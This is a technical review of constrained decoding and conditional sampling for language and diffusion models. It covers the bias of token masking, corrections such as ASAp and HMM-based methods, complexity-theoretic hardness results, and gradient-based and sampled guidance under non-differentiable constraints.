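They tested this with a 128-token limit on function calls, in which a language model writes a structured request to another program. Ordinary masking satisfied the JSON constraint in about 95% of outputs, even within a sampler that weighted and resampled 16 partial outputs. Budget-aware masking satisfied it in all outputs. Compared with unconstrained generation, budget-aware masking was 10% slower and ordinary masking was 8% slower.

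A finite automaton can't track unlimited nesting, so *TruncProof* (Kato and Tarashima, 2026) uses a parser that keeps a stack of the JSON elements still to be completed. It calculates in advance the approximate minimum number of tokens each kind of element needs, and blocks any token after which the shortest ending would exceed the token limit. With the limit set only 10% above the length of the reference answer, all its outputs were valid JSON. With three existing masking tools, at most 36% of outputs were valid, mainly because the models used up tokens on spaces and line breaks.

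However, valid endings were often wrong. When Gemma2-2B always chose the most probable allowed token, only 21% of its outputs matched the reference. A tree search that tried many continuations before choosing each token raised this to 58%, but made generation about 20 times slower.

Budget-aware masking guarantees completion but does not remove the bias, as Kato and Tarashima acknowledge. It still checks only whether a token can lead to a valid output within the limit, not how likely that is. In the two-branch example, both endings fit within a generous limit, so A keeps its probability of 0.9. In the bracket example with a limit of 100 tokens, masking opens a new bracket with probability 0.6 at each step until the remaining tokens are just enough to close the open brackets. About a third of the outputs use all 100 tokens, although the average length under the target distribution is about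 three.

### Correcting the mask with estimates of h

Papers such as *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) used masking before anyone had analysed its bias. Park and colleagues then formalized the bias and proposed adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures (ASAp), the first correction that provably converges to the target.

ASAp starts from the mask, with an estimate ĥ of 1 for every prefix that can be completed and 0 for the rest. As it generates an output, it records how much probability the model gave to forbidden tokens at each step. It then works back from the end of the output to the beginning and updates each prefix it passed through:

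ĥ(s) = Σ_v p(v | s) · ĥ(sv).

The next draw uses the exact rule with ĥ in place of h. Prefixes that no sample has reached keep their initial value, so ĥ is never below h. Park and colleagues prove that ĥ converges to h as the number of samples grows, if the base model's outputs always end.

In the two-branch example, the first draw starts with A with probability 0.9, as under masking. If it does, ASAp lowers ĥ(A) to 0.01, because only 1% of the probability after A is valid. The next draw then starts with A with probability 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.1), or about 8%, which is close to the target's 9%. But if the first draw starts with B, ASAp lowers ĥ(B) to 0.9 and leaves ĥ(A) at 1. The probability of A then rises from 90% to 91%, slightly farther from the target. ASAp's output distribution can therefore get worse after some draws, even though its estimates of h can only improve.

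Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples from Mistral-7B for each of 36 tasks. On most tasks, ASAp's distribution moved towards the target, while masking's did not. On some, ASAp's KL divergence barely fell even after 2,000 samples. Where ASAp converged well, it tended to return correct answers more often than masking. On one string-manipulation problem where it converged quickly, ASAp returned a correct program 1,588 times and masking 12 times. On another, where ASAp converged slowly and masking had the lower KL divergence, ASAp returned a correct program 69 times and masking 363 times.

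ASAp did badly in later experiments that used fewer samples. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues found that after 100 samples on the SQLite task, ASAp was farther from the target than plain masking. Özgü and colleagues also stopped at 100 samples and found ASAp worse than masking on 11 of 14 grammars for bit-vector formulas, which are logical expressions about binary numbers. On their full SQL grammar, a single sample took about 84 minutes.

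*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains why ASAp converges slowly. ASAp can remove an error only after encountering it, and the number of possible errors grows exponentially with output length. The method works well when a few errors account for most of the invalid probability, as in the two-branch example.

Özgü and colleagues estimate h in advance instead. For each grammar, they draw 1,000 unconstrained outputs and label every prefix by whether its full output was valid. They then train a small model to predict this label from the next token and the state of the parser, which masking tools already compute. During generation, they multiply the probability of each allowed token by the model's prediction, so every token still has to pass the mask.

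With a logistic regression as the small model, the KL divergence from the target was lower than with masking on 12 of the 14 grammars. Outputs took 2.5 seconds on average, compared with 3.0 for masking, probably because the correction avoided choices that lead to long forced endings. Results on four SQL queries were mixed, and masking was the best method on one.

The training data must include enough valid outputs, though. In the SQLite task, a draw has a 0.4% chance of being valid, so 1,000 draws would contain about four valid outputs. Rohatgi and colleagues show that errors in a learned h can also accumulate over a long output.

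### Where masking is used, and when the bias is harmless

Masking is now a standard feature of the software that runs language models. The open-source tools Outlines and XGrammar compute masks from a format description. According to Özgü and colleagues, the SGLang serving engine includes both tools, and vLLM includes XGrammar. The program llama.cpp, which runs models on users' own machines, also accepts grammars. Dang and colleagues report that the OpenAI API uses constrained decoding too. As far as they know, all the systems they name use ordinary local masking, which doesn't guarantee that the output will be complete within the token limit.

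The bias is small when most of the base model's outputs already satisfy the constraint. Since m is at most 1, masking gives each feasible output x a probability of at least p(x), which equals Z · p_C(x). The total variation distance from the target is therefore at most 1 − Z, and KL(p_C ‖ q) is at most −log Z. If 95% of unconstrained outputs are feasible, the distance is at most 0.05. In the two-branch example, where Z is 0.099, the KL divergence is 1.8 nats and the bound is 2.31.

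The bias can also be small when Z is small, because masking is exact whenever all the allowed next tokens have the same h. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which a model picks each letter uniformly from a, b and c, and c is forbidden. For outputs of 20 letters, Z is only about 0.0003, but masking samples from the target exactly because a and b always leave the same chance of avoiding c later. On the 14 real bit-vector grammars of Özgü and colleagues, the KL divergence of masking ranged from 0.006 to 0.522 nats and was below 0.1 on half of them.

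Users who need one correct answer may care about accuracy more than fidelity. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, asked models to write TOML configuration files with and without masking by a grammar that covered TOML's whole syntax. Masking raised the share of files that exactly matched the reference from 31.3% to 48.1% for the small model Gemma-2-2B, which often made syntax errors. For Qwen3-Coder-Next-80B, which almost never did, the share was 62.5% either way.

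They then made one change to the grammar, forbidding the optional space before an equals sign. The larger model's share fell to 1.9%, and about 97% of its runs hit their token or time limit. The space doesn't change the meaning of a TOML file, but the model usually writes it, and the mask blocked it at every entry.

The same paper gives an example in TypeScript. One model began to call a function named isPalindrome, which it would normally have defined further down. The checker did not support calls to functions defined later, so it blocked the name after "is". The model then completed the word as isNaN, an existing function that tests for invalid numbers, and the resulting program compiled but gave wrong answers. The prefix "is" had passed the check because it had a valid completion, even though the model was unlikely to choose that completion. The exact rule would have made "is" less likely,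 but it would still have excluded the programs that the checker wrongly rejects, because the checker also defines C.

Constrained decoding can also make large models less accurate. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), a benchmark of structured output, the 405-billion-parameter model Hermes 4 was correct on the first attempt 92.5% of the time when it wrote plain JSON and 35.0% with constrained decoding. It reached 100% after rounds of repair. The paper tentatively attributes the lower accuracy under constrained decoding to the constraints forcing the model to choose improbable tokens.

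## How hard exact conditioning is

Suppose a base model produces 2^20 strings with equal probability, only one of them is feasible, and the check answers only yes or no. Rejection sampling needs 1,048,576 checks on average, because each draw has a 1 in 2^20 chance of success and the sampler can draw the same string twice. A program that checks the strings in random order without repeats, stopping at the feasible one, needs about 524,288. No method can do better on average, since each "no" rules out one string and gives no information about which of the others is feasible.

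Enumeration loses this advantage when more strings are feasible. With 1,023 feasible strings, rejection needs about 1,025 checks and enumeration about 1,024. Rejection takes 1/Z draws on average and returns an exact sample from the conditional target, so exact conditioning is hard only when Z is small.

A prefix check, which tests whether a partial string can still be completed to a feasible one, can greatly reduce the number of model calls. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts calls to a model that returns one random bit per call. If only one string of D bits is feasible, rejection takes 2^D · D calls on average, while redrawing each bit until it passes a prefix check takes 2D. For D = 20, that is about 21 million calls against 40. But the sampler has to be given the prefix check, because building one from a yes/no check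 on finished strings requires the same long search.

The search can be just as long when the constraint is simple and only the model is unknown. Botta and colleagues require a string of bits to have an even number of 1s. Their model picks every bit except the last at random, then sets the last bit to make the number of 1s odd, or even if the earlier bits match one secret prefix. A valid answer must be a string the model can produce, so the sampler has to find the secret prefix. For strings of 21 bits there are 2^20 possible prefixes, and trying a wrong one rules out only that one.

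### Counting solutions

These arguments depend on hidden information. An algorithm that can inspect both the model and the check might exploit their structure, so its limit is the computation it needs. Complexity theorists call an algorithm efficient, or polynomial-time, if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. NP is the class of yes/no problems for which an efficient algorithm can verify a proposed solution. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no NP-hard problem has an efficient algorithm, an assumption written as P ≠ NP.

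Producing even one feasible output can be NP-hard. In another example from Botta and colleagues, each bit of the output says whether to include a number from a list, and the included numbers must add up to a given total. With the list 3, 5, 8, 13 and the total 16, the feasible outputs are 1001 and 1110. Checking an output only requires adding the included numbers, but finding a feasible one is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. The task is equally hard for any base model that gives every string a positive probability, including a uniform one.

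Computing Z exactly can be harder still. Pachet and Roy (2026) prove this in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* by turning a logic formula into an autoregressive model. For a formula with m variables, the model first writes m random bits, which encode a truth assignment. It then evaluates the formula and, if the assignment satisfies it, writes the end marker, giving an output of m + 1 tokens. Otherwise, it writes one of two filler symbols before the end marker, giving m + 2 tokens.

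Now impose the constraint that the output has exactly m + 1 tokens. Each satisfying assignment has probability 2^−m, so

Z = (number of satisfying assignments) / 2^m.

The formula with clauses (a or b), (not a or c) and (not b or not c) is satisfied by two of its eight assignments, so a model that samples assignments uniformly satisfies it with probability Z = 1/4. Every next-token probability in this model is easy to compute, but computing Z exactly is as hard as counting the formula's solutions, because multiplying Z by the number of assignments gives that count. Counting the solutions of such formulas is #P-hard (pronounced "sharp P"), which means that an efficient algorithm for it could be used to count the solutions of any problem in NP efficiently. The count also shows whether a solution exists, so #P-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem in NP.

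The constraint in this proof is regular, meaning that a finite automaton can check it, and the automaton only has to count tokens. But the completion probability h after a few bits depends on how many settings of the remaining variables satisfy the formula, which can't be determined from the token count. So a simple constraint can be hard to condition on when the model's next token depends on the whole prefix.

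Pachet and Roy extend the result to lines of verse with a fixed number of syllables and to filling a gap before a fixed ending. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of computing the probability that a text ends in the word "love". Calculating this directly requires a sum over every possible beginning. For a 20-token text and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^89 beginnings.

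A sampler doesn't always need the exact value of Z. In the example with Z = 1/4, rejection returns an exact sample after four draws on average, and 10,000 draws estimate Z to within about one percentage point. Sampling becomes hard when Z may be tiny, because an efficient sampler for the target would find a satisfying assignment whenever one exists, which would solve an NP-hard problem. Finding the most probable output is also NP-hard. In Pachet and Roy's model, each satisfying output is twice as probable as any non-satisfying output, so checking the most probable output is enough to tell whether the formula has a solution.

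### The limits of left-to-right models

Pachet and Roy's model contains the formula, so each formula requires a different model. Kim and colleagues instead use one fixed model and one fixed check, and put the formula in the output. An output has the form "problem#assignment", and the check accepts it if the assignment satisfies the formula written before the #. The base model can be as simple as one that writes random symbols.

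Suppose an autoregressive model computed each next-token probability in polynomial time and had exactly the conditional target as its distribution. A user could test any formula by feeding the model the formula followed by # and multiplying the probabilities it assigns to those tokens. The product would be positive if the formula had a satisfying assignment and zero otherwise. This would solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, so if P ≠ NP, no such model exists, whatever its architecture or training.

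The theorem rules out an exact match but not a close approximation. If factoring is hard, even a close approximation is impossible for efficient autoregressive models in some cases. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) considers texts that consist of a number followed by its two prime factors. An ordinary program can generate them by multiplying two random primes, but a left-to-right model has to write the product first and then factor it. Under that assumption, every efficient autoregressive model has a total variation distance of at least 0.99 from the correct distribution once the numbers are long enough. Conditioning can produce such texts if the base model writes three random numbers and the check accepts them when the last two are primes whose product is the first.

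*Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this to any one-way function f, which is a function that is easy to compute but hard to invert. For random X, the pair (f(X), X) is hard to generate from left to right, even for samplers that only draw the next token and never compute a probability.

The difficulty here comes from having to write f(X) before X. The task is easy if the sampler can write X first, whether f(X) then goes after X or is inserted in front of it. A sampler with enough private memory could also choose X in advance and then write f(X) followed by X. A few bits of memory don't help much, because k bits can be replaced by making the sampler roughly 2^k times as large, as Arnon and colleagues show. But a black-box check doesn't show which order would make the task easy or what to choose in advance.

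### Hardness with differentiable constraints

The results so far concern discrete outputs, where there is no gradient to follow. Gupta, Jalal and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable*, prove a similar result for a smooth constraint. In tasks such as reconstructing an MRI scan, the user has m noisy measurements y = Ax + noise of an unknown image x, where A is a known matrix and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation β. The target is

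p(x | y) ∝ p(x) · exp(−‖Ax − y‖² / 2β²).

This is the soft version of conditioning, with the squared mismatch as the violation function. The log of the second factor has gradient Aᵀ(y − Ax)/β², which takes two matrix multiplications to compute.

In the hard example, each output of the base model contains random bits s and an encoding of f(s), where f is a one-way function. Generating such outputs is easy because the model can choose s first and then compute f(s). The measurements cover only the encoding of f(s), so a conditional sampler has to invert f to find a matching s. The gradient above moves the measured coordinates towards their observed values, but it is zero in the coordinates of s, so it doesn't help find s.

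Gupta and colleagues also had to show that a diffusion model can learn this distribution. If the outputs listed s and f(s) directly, estimating the noise at intermediate noise levels might be hard. They therefore encode each bit of f(s) as a tiny shift in a fine grid of allowed values. Strong noise hides the shifts, so the network doesn't need to account for them until late in generation, when they are easy to read. A polynomial-size network can then estimate the noise accurately enough, and unconditional sampling is provably fast.

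If one-way functions exist, as nearly all of cryptography assumes, conditional sampling in this example takes more than polynomial time. If some one-way function takes exponential time to invert, sampling takes at least 2^{cm} time for some constant c > 0. Rejection sampling takes about 2^{c′m · log log d} time, multiplied by a polynomial in the number of coordinates d. For a million coordinates, log log d is about 2.6, so rejection sampling is nearly optimal in the worst case. The bound also applies to particle methods, which would need exponentially many particles.

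*Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) gives a simpler example of the same kind. The base model picks d signs x₁, …, x_d, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Given whole numbers w₁, …, w_d, the violation is the square of the signed sum w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d. It is zero when the signs split the numbers into two groups with equal totals, as in 3 + 5 − 8 = 0. Deciding whether such a split exists is NP-hard.

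Moitra and colleagues multiply the probability of each output by exp(−(d + 5) · violation). A wrong split has a violation of at least 1, so its weight is at most e^{−(d+5)} times that of a correct one. There are at most 2^d wrong splits, so if any correct split exists, the wrong ones together get less than 1% of the probability. Even an approximate sampler would then usually find a correct split. The violation is a smooth quadratic function that depends on x only through one weighted sum, so having its gradient or a simple formula for it doesn't make the task easy.

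The proof requires the numbers w to be exponentially large, and it doesn't rule out an algorithm whose running time grows with their size. Other smooth functions are easy to handle. If the logarithm of the weight is linear in x, Moitra and colleagues obtain the noise estimates for the new distribution by querying the original network at a shifted point and adding a constant vector.

The hardness also depends on the target. A later paper, *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026), measures closeness to the base model by Wasserstein distance instead of KL divergence. The sampler then moves each draw to a nearby point with a smaller violation, which it can do efficiently for the quadratic above. This doesn't solve the splitting problem, because the moved coordinates are generally no longer +1 or −1. The KL target keeps the base model's outputs and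 changes only their probabilities, so sampling from it requires finding the rare combinations of signs that work.

### What the worst cases leave open

These theorems show that no method is efficient for every model and every constraint, but a particular grammar or scanner may still allow an efficient one. In *Posterior Sampling by Combining Diffusion Models with Annealed Langevin Dynamics*, Xun, Gupta and Price (2025) call the distribution in the diffusion proof "bizarre" and expect real images to behave much better.

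A rough initial estimate can provably make conditional sampling efficient. In a simplified version of the hard example, the possible outputs lie very close to points (s, f(s)) whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. If the estimate is within distance 1/3 of the true output, rounding each of its coordinates recovers s, so the sampler doesn't have to invert f and only needs to sample from a single Gaussian.

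The general theorem requires the base distribution to be nearly log-concave around the estimate. A density is log-concave if its logarithm never curves upwards, so it can't have several separate peaks. The sampler first draws an output near the estimate from the diffusion model. It then adjusts it in small random steps along the gradient, while tightening the measurement constraint in stages. For MRI, older reconstruction methods could supply the estimate.

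This result helps less with black-box checks. The sampler targets the distribution conditioned on both the measurements and the rough estimate, so if feasible outputs lie in several distant regions, it samples only the region near the estimate. *Efficient Approximate Posterior Sampling with Annealed Langevin Monte Carlo* (2025) notes the same obstacle, which is that accurate local samples can't be combined into an accurate global one. Combining them would require the total probability of each region, which is as hard to compute as Z. For the splitting problem, an estimate close enough to give the signs would already solve it.

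### Exact computation with a bounded state

Some constraints are easy for any autoregressive model. If the output must begin with given words, the sampler writes them and lets the model continue, which gives exact samples from the conditional target. A much larger class of constraints becomes easy if the model has a bounded state, meaning that a fixed-size summary of the prefix contains everything that affects later tokens. For example, the next token depends only on the last token in a first-order Markov model, and on the last n − 1 tokens in an n-gram model.

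Suppose a finite automaton checks the constraint. A prefix then matters only through its last token u and the automaton's current state a. Let h_r(u, a) be the completion probability with r tokens left. With no tokens left, it is 1 if a is an accepting state and 0 otherwise. Working backwards from there,

h_r(u, a) = Σ_v p(v | u) · h_{r−1}(v, a′),

where a′ is the automaton's state after it reads v. This method is called dynamic programming, and it computes each value once and reuses it for every prefix that leads to the same pair.

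Consider again three random digits, exactly one of which must be 1. The automaton only tracks how many 1s have appeared. With one digit left, h is 1/2 whether there has been no 1 or one 1. With two digits left, h is 1/2 if there has been no 1 and 1/4 if there has been one. The exact rule therefore starts with 1 with probability

(1/2 · 1/4) / (1/2 · 1/4 + 1/2 · 1/2) = 1/3,

whereas masking does so with probability 1/2. For 100 digits, the calculation takes a few hundred multiplications, although there are 2^100 strings.

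A more complicated constraint can make exact sampling hard even when the model has a bounded state. *Sampling Markov Models under Constraints* (Rivaud and Pachet, 2018) studies Markov models of music in which certain notes must equal certain earlier ones. In general, sampling from these models is as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary set of pairwise constraints, but it becomes easy when the spans between matched notes don't overlap. If the constraint is an unambiguous context-free grammar, meaning that each string has only one parse, sampling a string of length n takes time proportional to n³.

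Ambiguity, where one string has several accepting paths, can make exact counting hard even for finite automata. A deterministic automaton has at most one next state for each token, while a nondeterministic one can have several, and it accepts a string if any path ends in an accepting state. Rivaud and Pachet build an automaton with one branch for each clause of a formula, and each branch accepts the assignments that break its clause. For the clauses (a or b) and (a or c), each branch accepts two assignments, but setting all three variables to false breaks both clauses. The automaton therefore has four accepting paths for only three strings. Dynamic programming counts paths, so it returns four, and counting the strings exactly is #P-hard in general.

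Any nondeterministic automaton can be converted into a deterministic one, but the result may be exponentially larger. A nondeterministic automaton needs about 20 states to check whether the 20th token from the end is a keyword, while a deterministic one needs about a million.

### Hidden Markov approximations

A neural language model's next token can depend on the whole prefix, so the model has no small bounded state. *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (Zhang, Dang and colleagues, 2023) therefore approximates the language model with a hidden Markov model, which has a fixed number of hidden states. At each step, the hidden Markov model generates one token and then moves at random to its next hidden state. Both the token and the next state depend only on the current hidden state, so dynamic programming applies.

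Zhang and colleagues draw samples from the language model and fit the hidden Markov model to them. At each step of generation, they use the fitted model to compute the probability ĥ that the constraint will hold after each possible next token. They apply the exact rule with ĥ in place of h, still taking p from the language model. Tokens that make the constraint impossible get ĥ = 0, so the finished output always satisfies the constraint. For a new constraint, they redo the calculation without further training.

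The sampler's accuracy depends on how well ĥ matches h. In the two-branch example, if the hidden Markov model estimated h(A) at 0.02 instead of 0.01 and h(B) correctly, the sampler would start with A 17% of the time instead of 9%. Doubling both estimates would change nothing, because only their ratio matters. Kim and colleagues point out that the approach also needs constraints with a suitable finite structure, such as required keywords, and can't easily handle an arbitrary yes/no program.

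Ctrl-G, a later tool, extended the approach to deterministic automata. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (Sun and Meel, 2026) extends it to nondeterministic automata with NFA-LM, which estimates ĥ by sampling. NFA-LM works backwards from the end of the output and stores random samples of valid endings for each pair of automaton state and hidden state. When several paths accept the same ending, it uses a fixed rule to keep only one path and avoid double counting. It then estimates the total probability of the valid endings from the number stored.

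The running time is polynomial in the output length n, the size of the automaton and 1/ε, where ε is the permitted relative error in ĥ. With high probability, the total variation distance between the resulting distribution and the one that uses the exact ĥ is at most nε. Sun and Meel set ε = 0.1 and allowed up to 64 tokens in their experiments. The bound for the longest outputs is then 6.4, which is uninformative because total variation distance can't exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would multiply the running time by about 4,000. But on the 232 constraints for which they could compute ĥ exactly, the largest relative error was about 0.003, much smaller than the permitted 0.1.

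One experiment tested 500 constraints with the language model Gemma-4-E2B and a time limit of 256 seconds. A language model graded the valid outputs on a scale from 1 to 4.

| Method | Constraints satisfied | Average time | Quality of valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 45.4% | 1.0 s | 2.70 |
| Masking with XGrammar | 100% | 2.5 s | 1.84 |
| Ctrl-G | 43.4% | 155.6 s | 2.71 |
| NFA-LM | 100% | 28.5 s | 2.48 |

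Ctrl-G failed mostly on larger constraints, where the deterministic automata became too big, so its quality score is based on an easier set of constraints. Masking was fast, but the model often put off satisfying the constraint. In one task, a keyword had to appear on both sides of the word "and". With masking, the model finished its sentence, then repeated "end" dozens of times and added the missing part only near the length limit. NFA-LM produced a natural sentence that used the keyword twice.

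Approximate counting can also be done in polynomial time for context-free grammars, but the best known running time grows as n^57, which is 10^57 for ten tokens. For automata, Sun and Meel's guarantee covers only the error in estimating ĥ. It doesn't bound the difference between the hidden Markov model and the language model, so the output can still be far from the target conditional distribution.

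## Why gradient-based steering fails when constraints are not differentiable

A continuous diffusion model reaches its output in many small steps, so a sampler can steer it by shifting each step slightly towards the feasible set. The exact rule multiplies the probability of each possible next state z′ by h(z′)/h(z), where z is the current noisy state. For a small step,

log h(z′) ≈ log h(z) + (z′ − z) · ∇ log h(z).

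The base model draws z′ from a Gaussian, and multiplying a Gaussian by the exponential of a linear function only moves its mean. Conditioning therefore moves the mean along ∇ log h(z), the direction in which log h rises fastest.

The same result is often written with scores. The score of a distribution is the gradient of its log density, and the network's noise estimate supplies the score of the base model's noisy states, ∇ log p_t(z). Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe derive the score that leads to the conditional target:

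∇ log p_t^C(z) = ∇ log p_t(z) + ∇ log h(z).

Guidance means adding an estimate of the last term during sampling. This term is hard to compute because h(z) depends on all the clean outputs that z could have come from. The usual approximation considers only one of them, the network's predicted clean sample x̂(z). Graikos, Jojic and Samaras (2024), in *Fast constrained sampling in pre-trained diffusion models*, describe how this works when part of an image is missing. The violation is the squared difference between the known pixels and the same pixels in x̂(z). The sampler differentiates it with respect to x̂ and uses the chain rule to carry the result back through the network to z. For a violation function V and penalty strength β, this plug-in gradient is

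∇ log h(z) ≈ −β · ∇ V(x̂(z)).

Applying V to z itself would avoid differentiating the network, but *Improved Constrained Generation by Bridging Pretrained Generative Models* (2026) warns that such gradients are unreliable at high noise, where z looks nothing like real data. The plug-in gradient is biased, as Ouyang, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation*, because it scores the average clean sample instead of averaging the scores of the individual clean samples.

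### A Gaussian example

Suppose the clean value x is standard normal, the noisy value is z = x + ε with standard normal noise ε, and x is feasible if it is above 2. Given z, the clean value is normal with mean z/2 and variance 1/2, so

h(z) = P(x > 2 | z) = 1 − Φ((2 − z/2) / √0.5),

where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a. At z = 0, h is about 0.0023 and the gradient of log h is about 2.2. The predicted clean value is 0, which fails the check. A small change in z leaves it failing, so the gradient of the check is 0.

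| Noisy value z | Predicted clean value | h(z) | Exact gradient of log h | Gradient of the check at the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0023 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.079 | 1.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.56 | Undefined |
| 6 | 3 | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0 |

The check jumps from 0 to 1, but h changes smoothly, because each z is compatible with a range of clean values and increasing z moves more of this range above 2. The gradient that guidance needs therefore exists even for a yes/no check, but the sampler can't get it by differentiating the check.

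A graded check only partly solves the problem. With the violation max(0, 2 − x), the plug-in gradient is β/2 when z is below 4 and zero when z is above 4. Setting β to 4.4 gives the correct value of 2.2 at z = 0, but it also gives 2.2 at z = 2, where the exact value is 1.3. Increasing β is meant to enforce the constraint more strictly, but it makes the plug-in gradient grow without limit, while the exact gradient for the soft version levels off at 2.2 at z = 0. Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe describe the same problem in methods that treat a hard constraint as a very precise measurement, where the gradients become unstable and are informative only very close to the feasible set.

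Tokens are discrete, so a parser that checks text has no gradient. A simulator's output may vary smoothly with its input, but if the simulator runs as a separate program, the sampler receives only that output and can't apply the chain rule to the calculations behind it.

These obstacles rule out differentiating the check, but there are other ways to estimate the gradient of log h. Because conditional sampling is computationally hard in the worst case, none of them can be both efficient and accurate for every model and constraint.

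### Estimates from sampled outcomes

If z = x + σε, the score of the noisy states equals (E[x | z] − z)/σ², where E[x | z] is the average clean sample that could have produced z. The same formula holds for the conditional target if the average includes only feasible samples. Subtracting one from the other gives

∇ log h(z) = (E[x | z, x ∈ C] − E[x | z]) / σ².

The guidance therefore points from the average clean sample to the average feasible one. In the Gaussian example at z = 0, these averages are 0 and 2.2, and σ is 1, so the guidance is again 2.2.

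This formula needs only a yes/no check. The sampler completes z with the base model n times, checks each result and averages those that pass. The network's prediction supplies the other average. Each estimate takes n checks and n runs of the remaining denoising steps. If at least one completion passes, the estimate is unbiased, assuming the completions and the prediction are exact. In the example, the feasible values have a standard deviation of only 0.2, so one passing completion gives a good estimate.

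However, finding a feasible sample takes 428 checks on average. With 20 checks, 95% of attempts find none, and the estimate is undefined. If the sampler applies no guidance in those cases, the average guidance is about 0.1 instead of 2.2.

Dou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Guidance for Discrete Diffusion Models via Gradient-Informed Logit Correction*, use a cheaper estimate for masked diffusion models. The network's token probabilities, unlike the tokens, can change by small amounts. One run of the network gives logits η, the numbers that it converts into probabilities for each position. The sampler fills all the masked positions independently from these probabilities, n times over, and gives each result a score r_i. It then calculates

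g = (1/n) Σ_i A_i · ∂ log p̃(x⁽ⁱ⁾ | z) / ∂η, with A_i = (r_i − mean score) / (standard deviation of the scores).

Here p̃ is the product of the separate token probabilities. Adding g/β to the logits makes the tokens in high-scoring samples more likely.

Suppose one position is equally likely to be A or B, and four samples contain A, A, B and B. Only the first passes a yes/no check, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.43, which gives the first sample a weight A_i of 1.73 and the others −0.58. With β = 1, the logit of A rises by 0.29 and the logit of B falls by 0.29, which raises the probability of A from 50% to 64%. If all four samples had failed, every score would equal the mean and the formula would divide zero by zero. A small constant in the denominator avoids the error, but every weight is then zero and the sampler gets no guidance.

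Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the strength of the guidance. For a yes/no check and many samples, the formula approaches ∇h / √(h(1 − h)), while the gradient of log h is ∇h / h. When h is 0.01, the correction is about a tenth as strong as it should be at β = 1.

Filling the positions independently adds a bias that more samples can't remove. In the earlier example of two random digits that must differ, making the first more likely to be 1 doesn't change the chance that they differ, so the gradient is zero. Once one digit is fixed, the gradient for the other correctly points toward the opposite digit.

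Dou and colleagues tested the method on a model trained on about 700,000 DNA sequences of 200 letters each, aiming to generate sequences that strongly activate genes in a human cell line. One neural network scored the samples during generation, and another, trained on separate data, evaluated the 640 final sequences. Guidance raised predicted activity from 0.17 to 5.21, with one network run and 20 scores per step. Among methods that compare several candidates at each step, the best reached 4.84, with 20 network runs and 20 scores. The guided sequences were less likely under the base model, with an approximate log-likelihood of −270 against −261.

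Differentiating the scorer worked better in this test, reaching an activity of 7.04 with only five scores per step. To do this with discrete tokens, Dou and colleagues give the scorer an actual sequence but calculate the derivative as if the tokens were adjustable mixtures. They skip the denoising network's derivative because they found it numerically unstable. In a protein design task, 34.4% of designs succeeded without guidance, 69.8% with sampled estimates and 82.4% with derivatives. For small molecules, however, sampled estimates came closer to the target than derivatives did on all six properties tested.

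The comparison supports sampled guidance for black-box scores, but its scorers were neural networks that gave graded scores, so even poor samples received different scores. A yes/no check that rejects almost everything would often give all 20 samples the same score.

### Finite differences

A finite difference estimates a slope by running the check at nearby points. This usually doesn't work for a yes/no check. In the Gaussian example, the clean values −0.1 and 0.1 both fail the check, so the estimated slope is zero.

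Larger random perturbations can help. Zampini, Christopher and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Constrained Generation With Stable Diffusion Models*, replace a simulator f with its average over perturbed inputs, f̄(x) = E[f(x + νε)], where ε is Gaussian noise and ν sets its width. The average is smooth even if f is not, and its gradient requires only outputs of f:

∇f̄(x) = (1/ν) · E[f(x + νε) · ε].

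Each estimate uses M random perturbations and takes M simulator runs. It is unbiased for the gradient of f̄, which may differ from the gradient required for guidance. We can see the effect on a yes/no check by letting f be the check in the Gaussian example, smoothing it around the predicted clean value 0, and differentiating log f̄ with respect to z.

| Width ν | Chance that one perturbed value passes | Resulting guidance at z = 0 |
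|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00003 | 4.2 |
| 0.71 | 0.0023 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 0.023 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.38 |

A width of 0.71 gives the exact answer because it matches the spread of clean values given z. Wider perturbations find feasible values more often but make the guidance too weak. If none of the perturbed values passes, the estimated gradient is zero. With ten runs at the correct width, this happens 98% of the time. For images, independent noise on each pixel also produces inputs the model would not generate, so matching the width may not be enough.

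The variance of a gradient estimated from perturbations grows with the number of variables. For a linear function of d variables, the expected squared error with M perturbations is (d + 1)/M times the squared length of the gradient, even if one subtracts the unperturbed output to reduce noise. With 1,000 variables and ten perturbations, the typical error is about ten times as long as the gradient.

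Zampini and colleagues nevertheless got useful corrections from ten perturbations when designing cellular structures with a prescribed stress–strain curve, which shows how strongly a material resists as it deforms. They checked structures with Abaqus, a commercial program that simulates mechanical behaviour. In one example, successive corrections reduced the squared error between the actual and target curves from 179.5 to 1.2. The average error was 1.4, compared with 6.4 for an earlier specialized model and 7.1 for a diffusion model given the target as input. Physically invalid shapes made up 5% of the results, compared with 20% for the specialized model and 55% for the diffusion model.

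Five corrections were enough, and each took about 30 seconds. The simulator returned a whole curve, which showed how far even a bad design was from the target. The experiment measured how well designs met the specification, but not whether the method samples the feasible designs in the right proportions.

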